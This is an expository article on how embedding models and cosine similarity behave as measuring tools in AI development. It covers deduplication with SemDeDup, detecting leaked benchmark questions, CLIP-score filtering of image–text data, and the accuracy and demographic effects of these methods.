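# Embedding models as measuring instruments in AI development

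## What an embedding model keeps and what it discards

An embedding model, or encoder, is a trained neural network that turns an input such as a photograph, a sentence or a recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, called the input's embedding. Inputs that are alike in the ways that mattered during training get similar embeddings, so a program can compare two photographs by comparing their embeddings.

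AI developers compare embeddings to find duplicates in their training data, to choose which examples to train on, and to grade their systems' outputs. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2025) lists embedding-based clustering as one way to remove duplicates from language models' training data, and similarity-based selection as one way to choose what to keep. In each case the embedding model serves as a measuring instrument, and it detects a difference between two inputs only if that difference changes the embedding.

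### Vectors and cosine similarity

An encoder is a function f that takes an input x and returns a vector f(x) of d numbers. In common encoders, d is between a few hundred and about 4,000. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths.

The vectors a = (3, 4, 0) and b = (4, 3, 0) have a dot product of 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 24. Each has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, which means they point in nearly the same direction. The cosine similarity of a and c = (0, 0, 2) is 0. Doubling a to (6, 8, 0) changes neither similarity, because the length cancels out.

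### How the training task decides what survives

Developers create f by training a network on a chosen task until it does the task well. The embedding tends to keep information that helps with the task. It may keep other information too, but the training does nothing to ensure this.

Classification is the simplest case. Inception-v3 is an image classifier trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022) describes how researchers later used the 2,048 numbers in its second-to-last layer as a general embedding of images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a widely used score for image generators, is based on that embedding. The classification task requires the embedding to separate a beagle from a basset hound, but not a natural smile from a distorted one. *Exposing flaws of generative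 model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) mapped which parts of an image most influenced FID, and for photographs of faces those parts typically lay outside the face.

Contrastive training needs no labels. SimCLR, the method of *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), makes two altered copies of each photograph by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. Such alterations are called augmentations. The network has to give the two copies similar embeddings u and v, and to push u away from the copies of other photographs. It does so by minimising

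−log [ exp(cos(u, v)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(u, w)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over every other copy w in the batch, v included, and τ is a small constant, the temperature. A network whose output changed with colour would do badly here, since the two copies differ in colour. The designers intended this. Two crops of one photograph usually share a similar spread of colours, and without colour distortion the network could match them on that alone.

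Embeddings trained to ignore colour can do poorly on tasks that depend on it. *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling red cars from yellow ones. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021), stronger colour distortion during training left less colour information in the embedding and lowered accuracy at classifying flowers and food.

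"Discards" is a little too strong. In one experiment, the SimCLR researchers added random rotation to the augmentations, then trained a small network to predict which of four angles had been used. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy was 25.6% using the layer on which the loss acts directly, but 67.6% using the earlier layer that SimCLR's users normally take as the embedding. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to tell from an embedding which of 30 alterations, if any, an image had undergone. The networks were right more than 93% of the time with all six encoders tested, including SimCLR. *Feature Dropout* (2022) objects to the whole account on the grounds that developers who wanted embeddings to ignore colour could simply convert every image to greyscale, and they generally don't.

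CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, pairs an image encoder with a text encoder. Its contrastive training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. The caption has the same role as cropping and colour distortion in SimCLR, a parallel that *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) draws explicitly, so the embeddings keep mostly what captions mention. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-shot Transfer in CLIP* (2023) found that in a significant portion of the pairs in MSCOCO, a standard captioned dataset, the caption omits at least one visible object. Finer distinctions appear even less often. In 10 million captions, *SuperCLIP* (2025) counted "man" together with "newspaper" 333 times, but only 6 times with a word indicating whether the man was real or a statue.

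DINOv2 is an image encoder that Meta trained without labels or captions. One copy of the network learns to reproduce the output that a second, slowly changing copy gives for a different crop of the same image. Stein and colleagues found that DINOv2 usually responds to the layout of the whole image as well as to the main objects, whereas CLIP concentrates on the main objects. Developers also use contrastive training to make sentence encoders, fine-tuning a language model on pairs of related sentences until cosine similarity roughly follows similarity of meaning.

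### Blind spots and false differences

A *blind spot* is a difference that matters to people or to a task but barely changes the embedding. A *false difference* changes the embedding greatly but does not matter to people or to the task.

Suppose three numbers describe a photograph of a car completely: shape, lighting and colour. Suppose the encoder keeps shape and lighting and drops colour. A red car (3, 4, 1) and a yellow car of the same shape in the same light (3, 4, 9) both become (3, 4), and their cosine similarity is 1. On the full descriptions it would have been 0.65. Nothing that works from the embeddings alone can tell these cars apart, however sophisticated it is, because it receives the same numbers twice. Now photograph the red car at night, (3, −4, 1). Its embedding is (3, −4), and its cosine with the daytime picture is (9 − 16)/25 = −0.28. By this measure the red car is identical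 to the yellow one and quite unlike itself. (If the task were to sort photographs by time of day, the change in lighting would of course be a real difference.)

Real encoders more often shrink a coordinate than drop it. If this one divided colour by 100, the two cars would become (3, 4, 0.01) and (3, 4, 0.09). A small trained network could still separate them, but their cosine similarity would be 0.9999. An embedding can therefore contain information that barely affects a similarity score.

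Embeddings seem to retain negation even when similarity scores don't reflect it properly. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that adding "not" to a phrase shifts its embedding by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction, but that similarity scoring between images and text doesn't use this shift properly. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) tested two encoders that match sounds with text and found that a negated query was at least as close to the same query without the negation as to a paraphrase that kept its meaning. Embedding models also handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 text encoders averaged 54% accuracy on retrieval questions that depended on a numerical detail, where guessing gives 50%.

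### Why a cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning

Even an encoder that captures the right differences does not measure them on a natural scale. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed this for linear recommender models, which predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. If training fixes only the predictions, the cosines are arbitrary. For example, suppose a user has the vector (2, 1) and two items have (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predictions are 3 and 1, and the cosine between the items is 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 10, the user becomes (0.2, 1) and the items become (10, 1) and (10, −1). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine between the items is now 99/101, or about 0.98.

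The proof covers only linear models trained with one common objective. A second objective, which penalises the user and item vectors separately, removes the freedom. Steck and colleagues expect similar problems in deep networks but have not proved them. Among other remedies, they suggest training directly on cosine similarity, as developers of sentence encoders generally do.

Even so, different encoders do not share a common scale. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) ran six sentence encoders on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. All six ranked the pairs much as the human raters did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. But the share of pairs scoring 0.8 or more ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across the encoders. People rated 24.5% of the pairs that high.

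Part of the reason is the training temperature τ, which was 0.01 for E5, one of the six. At that setting, a cosine gap of 0.05 becomes a factor of e⁵, about 148, in the loss, so training can succeed while even unrelated sentences keep high cosines. Tacheny corrected the readings by fitting, for each encoder, an increasing function from cosine to human rating. At a threshold of 0.8, the share of accepted pairs that people also rated at least 0.8 ranged from 29% to 73% across encoders before the correction and from 79% to 86% after it. The correction works well for scale, but it cannot make an encoder detect a difference it misses, because an increasing function never changes which of two pairs scores higher.

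Cosine similarity ranks texts less reliably for some encoders. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 encoders. No alternative beat cosine by a usable margin on encoders whose variation was spread evenly over many directions. On encoders where a few directions dominated, the best alternative raised the rank correlation with reference labels by 0.055 on average. Most of the fine-tuned sentence encoders tested were in the first group.

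### What a vector of fixed size cannot represent

The number of dimensions also limits which documents a query can return together. Suppose four documents are unit vectors in two dimensions, so that they lie on a circle, and a query returns the two nearest. Those two are always neighbours on the circle. There are six possible pairs, and no query can return either of the two pairs made of opposite documents.

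*On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. If every set of k documents out of n has a query that scores all k above the rest by a gap of at least 2γ, the number of such sets cannot exceed (1 + 1/γ)^d. Queries for two different sets must lie at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around the queries do not overlap. These balls all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes gives the bound. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, separating every possible pair from the rest requires at least 12 dimensions, every set of 100 at least 425, and every set of 1,000 at least 3,296.

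This limit is real, but for most purposes training matters a good deal more than the length of the vector. Weller and colleagues built a dataset, LIMIT, of 50,000 short descriptions with queries such as "who likes apples?", and leading encoders struggled to place even 20% of the right documents in their top 100. In a version with only 46 documents, encoders with thousands of dimensions still failed, although vectors optimised directly for the task needed just 12. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed k, a dimension growing only with the logarithm of n is enough for the largest possible margin. The most direct evidence comes from Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), who in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* kept the document embeddings fixed and searched for the best possible vector for each query. On nearly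 all of 20 datasets, these vectors would have recovered at least 95% of the relevant documents, while trained encoders rarely passed 50%.

### Pairs, single items and sets

Two of the main uses of embeddings are comparing pairs of texts and scoring single items. Developers count two texts as duplicates if their cosine similarity exceeds a threshold. The lack of a common scale matters most here, because a threshold chosen for one encoder corresponds to a different degree of similarity in another. Developers also score an image by comparing it with its caption, as in CLIP score filtering, or a translation by comparing it with a reference. If they then keep the top-scoring tenth, only the ranking matters.

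Developers also use embeddings to compare sets of images. FID and related metrics summarise the embeddings of thousands of real images and thousands of generated ones, then compute a distance between the two summaries. This comparison misses any differences that the encoder discards. With the toy encoder above, a generator that painted every car red but got shapes and lighting right would match the real photographs perfectly.

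### Goodhart's law

Each of these scores is a proxy, and a proxy can become less reliable once someone tries to raise it. The usual statement of this principle, Goodhart's law, is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to a 1975 remark on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin later reformulated and Marilyn Strathern popularised.

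The score is M = G + ξ, where G is the real goal and ξ is the error. Choosing items with a high M favours a high G, but it also favours a high ξ. How bad this is depends on how the errors are distributed. If G and ξ are independent bell curves and G has four times the variance of ξ, about four fifths of an extreme score comes from G and one fifth from ξ. Raising M still raises G, although M becomes less and less useful for telling which of the very top scorers are better. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. If huge errors are much more common than a bell curve allows, the highest scores are mostly error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), showed that G and M can then be negatively correlated among the top values of M.

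Those models treat the error as given, but optimisation can also reach inputs where the proxy makes new errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this extremal Goodhart. The proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range of inputs, but strong optimisation leaves that range. An encoder was trained on ordinary photographs or sentences, and nothing guarantees that its output tracks quality on inputs unlike them.

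It therefore matters how strongly the score is optimized. Filtering a fixed collection of photographs can only select errors already in it. Training a generator to raise the score can produce images that nobody would have collected, and these can get worse along any direction the encoder ignores, such as colour in the toy example, without lowering the score.

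## Removing duplicates by embedding distance

Web data contains many copies. One product photograph may appear on many shopping sites with different margins or colours, and exact file matching treats every version as new. For text, a common method called MinHash estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. It catches lightly edited copies but misses paraphrases. Embeddings can match these looser copies too, though their accuracy depends on which similarities and differences the encoder captures.

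### How SemDeDup works

In *SemDeDup*, Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023) described the procedure that many later pipelines follow, which starts by embedding every item. For images, they used CLIP's image encoder and ignored the captions. For text, they used the last-layer activations of OPT, a language model from Meta, at the document's final token.

The next step sorts the embeddings into k clusters with the k-means algorithm. The algorithm places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its cluster, and repeats the last two steps. Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair and counts two items as duplicates if the result is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number the developer chooses. From each group of duplicates, it keeps the item least similar to the cluster's centre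 and deletes the others.

Clustering makes it practical to search large datasets for duplicates. Comparing every item with every other takes about n² computations for n items, but dividing them into k clusters and comparing only items in the same cluster reduces this to about n²/k. For LAION-440M, a set of 440 million captioned web images, using 50,000 clusters of about 8,800 images each reduces the number of comparisons from about 1.9 × 10¹⁷ to a few trillion. The whole procedure took about 110 GPU-hours, compared with 11,541 for training a CLIP model on the full set.

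The program never compares items in different clusters, so it misses duplicates that are split between them. If two centres lie at 0 and 10 on a line, items at 4.9 and 5.1 go to different clusters even though they are almost identical. Using fewer, larger clusters would miss fewer such pairs but take more computation. Abbas and colleagues pruned LAION-440M to 40% of its size using 10,000, 50,000 and 70,000 clusters, and the resulting CLIP models classified ImageNet photographs with 66.6%, 66.9% and 67.1% accuracy. Keeping a random copy instead of the one farthest from the centre also gave 66.9%. Neither the number of clusters nor the choice of copy made much difference to the models' accuracy, although accuracy is only an indirect check on how many duplicates the program missed.

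### From the 2023 results to current use

LAION-440M was extremely repetitive. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another about 318,000 copies of an "Image not found" icon. Even a threshold of ε = 0.00095, which counts images as duplicates only if their cosine similarity is above 0.999, removed about a fifth of the images, and ε = 0.124 removed half. A CLIP model trained on the remaining half took half as long to train and scored 68.3% on ImageNet, compared with 68.7% for a model trained on the full set. Its average over 24 tasks was slightly higher, at 54.6% compared with 54.1%. Deleting images at random reduced performance far more.

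Accuracy on individual tasks changed much more than the average. Removing 37% of the images raised accuracy by 15 points on handwritten digits and lowered it by 6 on aerial photographs. The gains on text were smaller. On C4, a web corpus whose makers had already removed repeated three-sentence passages, pruning and then training for longer reached the same performance with 10–15% less computation.

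The method is now routine, and NVIDIA's data-curation toolkit includes it as a built-in step. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which trained a language model for manufacturing, combined MinHash with SemDeDup and removed about 80% of the documents. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) applied the same idea to video. It reused embeddings from the video encoder InternVideo2, already computed for filtering, and grouped them into 10,000 clusters. Keeping only the highest-resolution copy of each video removed about 30% of the training data.

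Developers can choose the threshold ε to reach a target dataset size, rather than by judging how alike two items must be to count as the same. Abbas and colleagues tuned it on a tenth of the clusters until the predicted size of the dataset matched their target. *Effective pruning of web-scale datasets based on complexity of concept clusters* (2024) likewise reports setting the threshold by hand to keep 63% of one image collection and 80% of another.

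### A negation, a name and a number

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, took the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and compared it with two others. One was a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. The other was the original with a negation added. The encoder gte-base gave the paraphrase a cosine of 0.82 and the negation 0.94. A deduplication program would treat them as follows:

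| Threshold | Paraphrase (0.82) | Negation (0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | keeps it: missed duplicate | keeps it: correct |
| 0.90 | keeps it: missed duplicate | deletes it: wrong deletion |
| 0.80 | deletes it: correct | deletes it: wrong deletion |

No threshold handles both sentences correctly, because the negation scores higher than the paraphrase. The program misses the duplicate at 0.95, and lowering the threshold to 0.80 catches it but also wrongly deletes the negation. At some thresholds in between, the program makes both errors. Eight of the nine encoders Cao tried on these sentences scored the negation higher, and one gave a tie.

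Errors like the one with the polar bears are not rare. Among benchmark pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent, the encoders in Cao's wider test placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation only 77% of the time.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that such comparisons mix up meaning with the amount of rewording, since negating a sentence usually adds one word, whereas paraphrasing it changes several. When the study compared edits without controlling for word overlap, reversals of meaning moved the embedding less than restatements in all 180 cases. When it matched the edits for word overlap, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Encoders therefore do respond to negation, but rewording can easily have a larger effect. A deduplication filter is still likely to rate a sentence as closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, because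 paraphrases on the web tend to share fewer words with the original than its negation does.

A single word affects the embedding even less in a long passage. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence of 40-odd words about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

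Names can cause both kinds of error, even with a single encoder. *SemanticALLI* (2026), a paper on reusing stored answers, reports a cosine of about 0.96 between requests for "DDA Revenue" and "GA4 Revenue" by channel under OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The two abbreviations stand for incompatible ways of crediting sales to marketing channels. *What is in a name?* (2025) used the same encoder to compare a short story with two others. The score was 0.741 for a version with a similar plot and new character names, and 0.808 for a different story that kept the original name. At a threshold of 0.8, the program would delete the different story and keep the retelling.

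Texts that differ only in their numbers are harder to judge. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* gives the example of clinical notes that record a blood pressure of 120/80 or 180/110 in otherwise identical words, which nobody would want to merge. But the web also has large groups of pages built from one template. Abbas and colleagues found texts in C4 that differed only in a place or a name, and counted removing them as a success. Whether that is right depends on what the model is for. A model learns little about language from a thousand tax pages with the same wording after the first few, but each page may contain a rate that appears nowhere else.

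### Voting instead of a single threshold

In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often pairs of documents with high embedding similarity were not duplicates. They were building a two-trillion-token English corpus and had already run MinHash. Their main remaining problem was template pages such as tax-rate tables and salary calculators, which formed clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents. The false-positive rate was 37.5% among pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.99 and 1, 54.5% between 0.95 and 0.96, and 85% between 0.90 and 0.92. Lowering the threshold finds more true duplicates, but near 0.9 most of the added pairs are false positives.

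Li and colleagues worried most about technical documents, which share so much vocabulary that their similarity scores are often near the top of the scale. Their method therefore requires more than one match before deleting a document. Each match adds penalty points according to its similarity, from 2 points in the lowest interval to 8 in the highest, and the program deletes the document only when the total exceeds 10. A page with one neighbour at 0.995 gets 8 points and is kept. If it has a second neighbour at 0.985, it gets 7 more points and the program deletes it.

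This lowered the false-positive rate from 85% to 44.4% in the lowest interval and from 37.5% to 28.0% in the top interval, which holds the closest matches. Under this rule, two duplicates with no other neighbours can never reach 10 points, so both stay unless exact matching or MinHash has already caught them. The rule therefore suits a corpus whose main problem is large families of template pages.

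The semantic step cut the corpus from 7.97 billion documents to 6.42 billion, a further 19.4%. Models with 3 billion parameters did worse on benchmarks when Li and colleagues left the step out. That comparison supports semantic deduplication in general but doesn't isolate the effect of the voting.

### Chains of matches and lost captions

Similarity is not transitive, so a program that links matching pairs into groups can group items that do not match each other. For example, three vectors at angles of 0°, 20° and 40° have a cosine similarity of 0.94 between neighbors but only 0.77 between the first and third. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would put all three in one group because the second matches both of the others.

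Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VL-Dedup*, showed how many errors such chains can cause in a collection of captioned images. One classifier, which combined embedding similarities with other signals, made no false match on the labelled test pairs, but when the researchers linked all its matches into groups, the groups joined 7.7 million pairs of records that showed different things. Capping the size of a group reduced that number to 385.

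Removing duplicates can lose information even when they are grouped correctly. SemDeDup compares images and ignores captions, but two copies of one photograph may have captions that mention different things. Liu and colleagues sampled 50 groups, where keeping one record per group meant deleting 187. Two AI auditors judged that 70 to 141 of those deletions lost a fact, depending on how strictly one counts. The researchers' own method uses a vision-language model, which processes images and text together, to check whether each caption adds something. It made 28 deletions in the same groups, and 5 to 15 of them lost a fact. On average, 10.5 to 21.1 of 28 randomly chosen deletions would have lost a fact, so most of the reduction in lost facts came from deleting fewer records.

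### Which people remain in the data

A nearly unchanged average can also hide changes for particular groups of people. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models on the full LAION-400M dataset, the half that SemDeDup kept, and the half that their own variant kept. Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 89.9% with the full data and 89.7% with either half.

They then tested the models on FACET, a set of photographs in which annotators labelled each person's occupation or activity, apparent gender, skin tone and age. For each of 52 occupations and activities, they measured how much more often a model recognised members of one group than members of another. In the table, 0 would mean that a model recognised both groups equally often.

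| Gap in recognition rate | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, average class | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Gender, worst class | 0.303 | 0.346 | 0.298 |
| Skin tone, average class | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Skin tone, worst class | 0.354 | 0.342 | 0.320 |
| Middle-aged against young, average class | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged against old, average class | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |

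SemDeDup widened the gender gaps and slightly narrowed the age gaps, with mixed results for skin tone. In an image-search test of 240 queries, such as a photo of a "smart person", the measure of how far the top 1,000 results skewed towards one gender also rose, from 0.123 to 0.153.

FairDeDup differs from SemDeDup only in which copy it keeps. The researchers wrote 330 short captions describing 110 combinations of age, gender, skin tone, race and ethnicity, and averaged the text embeddings for each combination. As the program works through a cluster, it tracks how well the images kept so far match each average. From the next group of duplicates, it keeps the image closest to the average with the weakest match. This has little downside because SemDeDup works about equally well whichever copy is kept. The measure of gender skew in image search fell back to 0.125, but the measure for age rose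 from 0.241 with the full data to 0.296.

To test whether the mechanism worked as intended, Slyman and colleagues also deduplicated the FACET photographs ten times, with different clusterings. Images of people outside the majority gender category made up 32.9% of the set at the start, 31.9% after SemDeDup and 32.3% after FairDeDup. The direction was consistent, but a shift of one percentage point is small, and LAION lacks the labels needed to measure the shift in the actual training data.

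The remedy has two weaknesses that come from the surrounding procedure. If k-means puts male and female dancers in separate clusters, the program cannot balance one against the other. The program also uses CLIP to determine which images match a description of a social group, so CLIP's biases affect the selection, as they do in filtering by CLIP score.

### Leaked test questions and translated copies

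Developers use the same comparison to look for benchmark questions in training data, because a model trained on those questions may score well without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. The usual check searches for shared strings of words or characters. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that this check can easily miss paraphrased questions. They had a language model reword the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Training on the reworded questions and answer options raised Llama 2 13B's score from 54.8% to 85.9%, and the search for shared word sequences didn't detect them.

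Embeddings did much better on paraphrases in the same language. Yang and colleagues tested two sentence encoders on 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three subjects, with a threshold of 0.5. They scored the results with F1, which is 1 when a method flags every rephrased pair and nothing else. An encoder trained mainly on English scored 0.985 on both algebra and sociology and 0.805 on US history. When they translated the questions into Chinese, its scores fell to 0.179, 0.020 and 0, respectively.

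An encoder that doesn't place translations close together will leave translated copies in a multilingual corpus, whatever threshold the developer sets. A multilingual encoder scored between 0.939 and 1 on the Chinese versions but, oddly, only 0.111 on the English rewordings of the history questions. Whether to remove translations depends on the purpose, since a developer building a multilingual model may want the same text in both languages, while someone checking for leaked questions wants neither. Translations between programming languages can also be hard to detect. Embeddings from CodeLlama, a code-writing model, gave an F1 of 0.903 for rewritten Python solutions but 0.438 when the solutions were translated into C.

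No single similarity threshold worked for every subject. A threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed rephrased sociology questions, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. Yang and colleagues therefore used embeddings only to retrieve the training items nearest to each test question, then had GPT-4 decide whether any of them was the same question. This method scored at least 0.94 on every rephrased or translated MMLU set. It also found that a training set generated by an OpenAI model contained reworded versions of 12.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

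Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, used the same two stages on a much larger scale. They embedded about 260 gigabytes of training text for the open model Olmo 3, took candidates from the 0.1% most similar to each test problem, and had a Gemini model judge whether they were duplicates. Few candidates with low cosine similarity were duplicates, but 60–85% of those above 0.8 were. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Their definition of a duplicate is broad and includes training tasks that merely cover the test problem, and exercises such as flattening a nested list are common anyway.

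No single standard decontamination method removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicate pairs. One of the methods also used embeddings, with a different encoder and a threshold of 0.8, and removed 0.2% of the MBPP duplicates.

Training on duplicates also had a different effect from training on texts that were similar but not duplicates. Olmo 3 scored 66% on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. After training on reworded versions of half the questions, it scored about 86% on both halves. When it was trained instead on the corpus texts with the highest cosine similarity to the questions, none of them duplicates, it scored between 65% and 69%. On a set of logic puzzles, training on such similar texts lowered accuracy from 36.9% to 22.9%. A cosine filter strict enough to remove all these texts would discard a lot of text that gives no unfair advantage. Spiesberger and colleagues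 recommend that the field build a small open model to judge whether two items are duplicates, and use it instead of similarity thresholds.

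## Filtering image–text pairs by CLIP score

A dataset of captioned images needs a check on each pair as well as deduplication, because much of the text attached to images on the web does not describe them. Developers usually take captions from alt-text, the HTML text that screen readers read aloud in place of an image. Site owners often leave it empty or fill it with keywords for search engines. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the home pages of the million most popular websites, in which 22.1% of images had no alt-text. Of the images with alt-text, 10.9% had something uninformative, such as "blank".

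The usual check is to embed the image and its text with CLIP, take the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and delete the pair if this CLIP score is too low. (Developers also use the same score to grade generated images.)

### Three thresholds

LAION, a group that publishes open datasets, made the method popular. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) collected images and alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data, removed duplicates, and then deleted every pair with a CLIP score below 0.3. About 413 million pairs remained. Its larger successor, *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), set the threshold at 0.28 for English text and at 0.26 for all other text, which it scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. That step removed around 90% of 50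 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion were in English. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of this collection.

A cosine of 0.3 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so even in pairs that pass the filter, the image and text embeddings are far from aligned. Like other cosines, the score depends on the encoder. In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) got their best results from a CLIP score filter by keeping the top-scoring 30% of a pool of web pairs. According to Hong and colleagues, this cutoff is 0.281 with the smaller of two OpenAI CLIP models and 0.243 with the larger, so a pair that scored 0.26 with both would pass only the larger model's filter.

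Hong and colleagues write that LAION chose its threshold to improve the resulting models' performance. The *LAION-400M* paper instead gives "human inspections" as the reason, which presumably means that people looked at examples and judged where the matches became poor. DataComp provided the systematic evidence on accuracy two years later.

### The gain in accuracy

DataComp is a benchmark for datasets. It fixes the pool of web pairs, the training code and the amount of computation, and participants choose only which pairs to keep. A new CLIP model is trained on each selection and evaluated on 38 zero-shot tests, meaning tests it was not trained on. To classify a photograph, the model finds the category name whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding.

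A model trained on all 12.8 billion pairs in the largest pool classified 72.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly and averaged 62.1% over the 38 tests. Keeping only the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score raised these figures to 76.4% and 65.0%. On a pool of 128 million pairs, the filter raised ImageNet accuracy from 17.6% to 27.3%. Random subsets never helped, so the gain came from which pairs the filter kept, not from the smaller dataset.

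The best cutoff is a compromise, because a stricter filter gives better matches on average but less variety and more repetition. The number of training examples processed is fixed, so training on 3.8 billion pairs uses each one more than three times, while training on the whole pool uses each pair once.

Gadre and colleagues got their best result by adding a second condition. They sorted the images into 100,000 clusters by CLIP embedding and kept only the clusters nearest to ImageNet's training images. The 1.4 billion pairs that met both conditions became the dataset DataComp-1B. A CLIP model trained on it reached 79.2% on ImageNet, compared with 75.5% for the OpenAI model used as the filter, which had the same size and training compute.

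Part of that gain, though, comes from choosing data that resembles the test. The second condition added 2.8 points on ImageNet but only 1.3 points on the average of the 38 tests. Across datasets, ImageNet accuracy has a correlation of 0.99 with that average, but its correlation with some individual tests is weak or negative. LAION's rule, which keeps pairs with English text and a CLIP score above 0.28, did better than the top-30% rule on tests of matching images to captions (62.0% versus 58.8%).

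### Which pairs the filter removes

A filter can improve the average and still discard data very unevenly across groups. To measure this, Hong and colleagues ran DataComp's top-30% filter on its smallest pool, a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, and 3.84 million passed. They then compared pass rates, the share of each group's pairs that the filter kept.

The researchers first searched the captions for words that name a group of people. Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "transgender" or "homosexual" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Captions that mentioned "woman" or "women" passed 61% of the time, about twice the rate for the whole pool, though these are English words and English captions pass more often than others. The researchers also compared captions that paired a common word with a term for women to captions that paired the same word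 with a term for men. "Queen", "girl" and "valentines" passed more often with a term for women, while "technology", "career" and "person" passed more often with a term for men. Captions that fit a stereotype seem to score slightly higher.

In a random sample of 100,000 captions, English accounted for 35.5% and had a pass rate of 0.48, the highest of any language. If 30% of the sample passed, as in the pool as a whole, then English made up about 57% of the captions that passed, and the other languages together had a pass rate of about 0.20. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next highest pass rates. Among web domains with at least 10,000 pairs, the national domains with the highest pass rates belonged mostly to Western countries, and those with the lowest belonged mostly to non-Western ones. News sites followed a similar pattern, with American and British sites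 having the highest pass rates.

The researchers ran 100,000 images through Amazon Rekognition, a commercial face-analysis service, and kept the roughly 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Rekognition labelled 42.1% more of these faces male than female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The male share of faces rose from about 59% to about 62% because images of male faces passed the filter at a rate 3.8 percentage points higher. A second method, which compared each face's CLIP embedding with photographs of people who had reported their own gender, gave pass rates of 28% for men and 25% for women.

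Hong and colleagues call this pattern *exclusion amplification*, meaning that a group already scarce in the raw data also loses a larger fraction of its pairs. It held for language and gender, and roughly for combinations of gender and age. Below the age of 20, where female faces outnumbered male ones, the female faces also passed more often. The pattern did not hold for race. By the embedding method, white faces made up 66.8% of the raw images, but Latino and Black faces passed more often, and only Asian faces passed less often.

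The researchers acknowledge other limits of the audit. They used software to guess the gender, age and race of the people shown, and such software makes more errors for some groups than for others. Keywords only roughly indicate who is in a picture. The comparison also cannot establish that CLIP penalises a group as such, because some kinds of image may come from websites that write worse alt-text. When the researchers looked only at English captions, the gaps between Western and non-Western regions shrank, and some non-Western regions had high pass rates. Much of the regional gap therefore seems to come from language.

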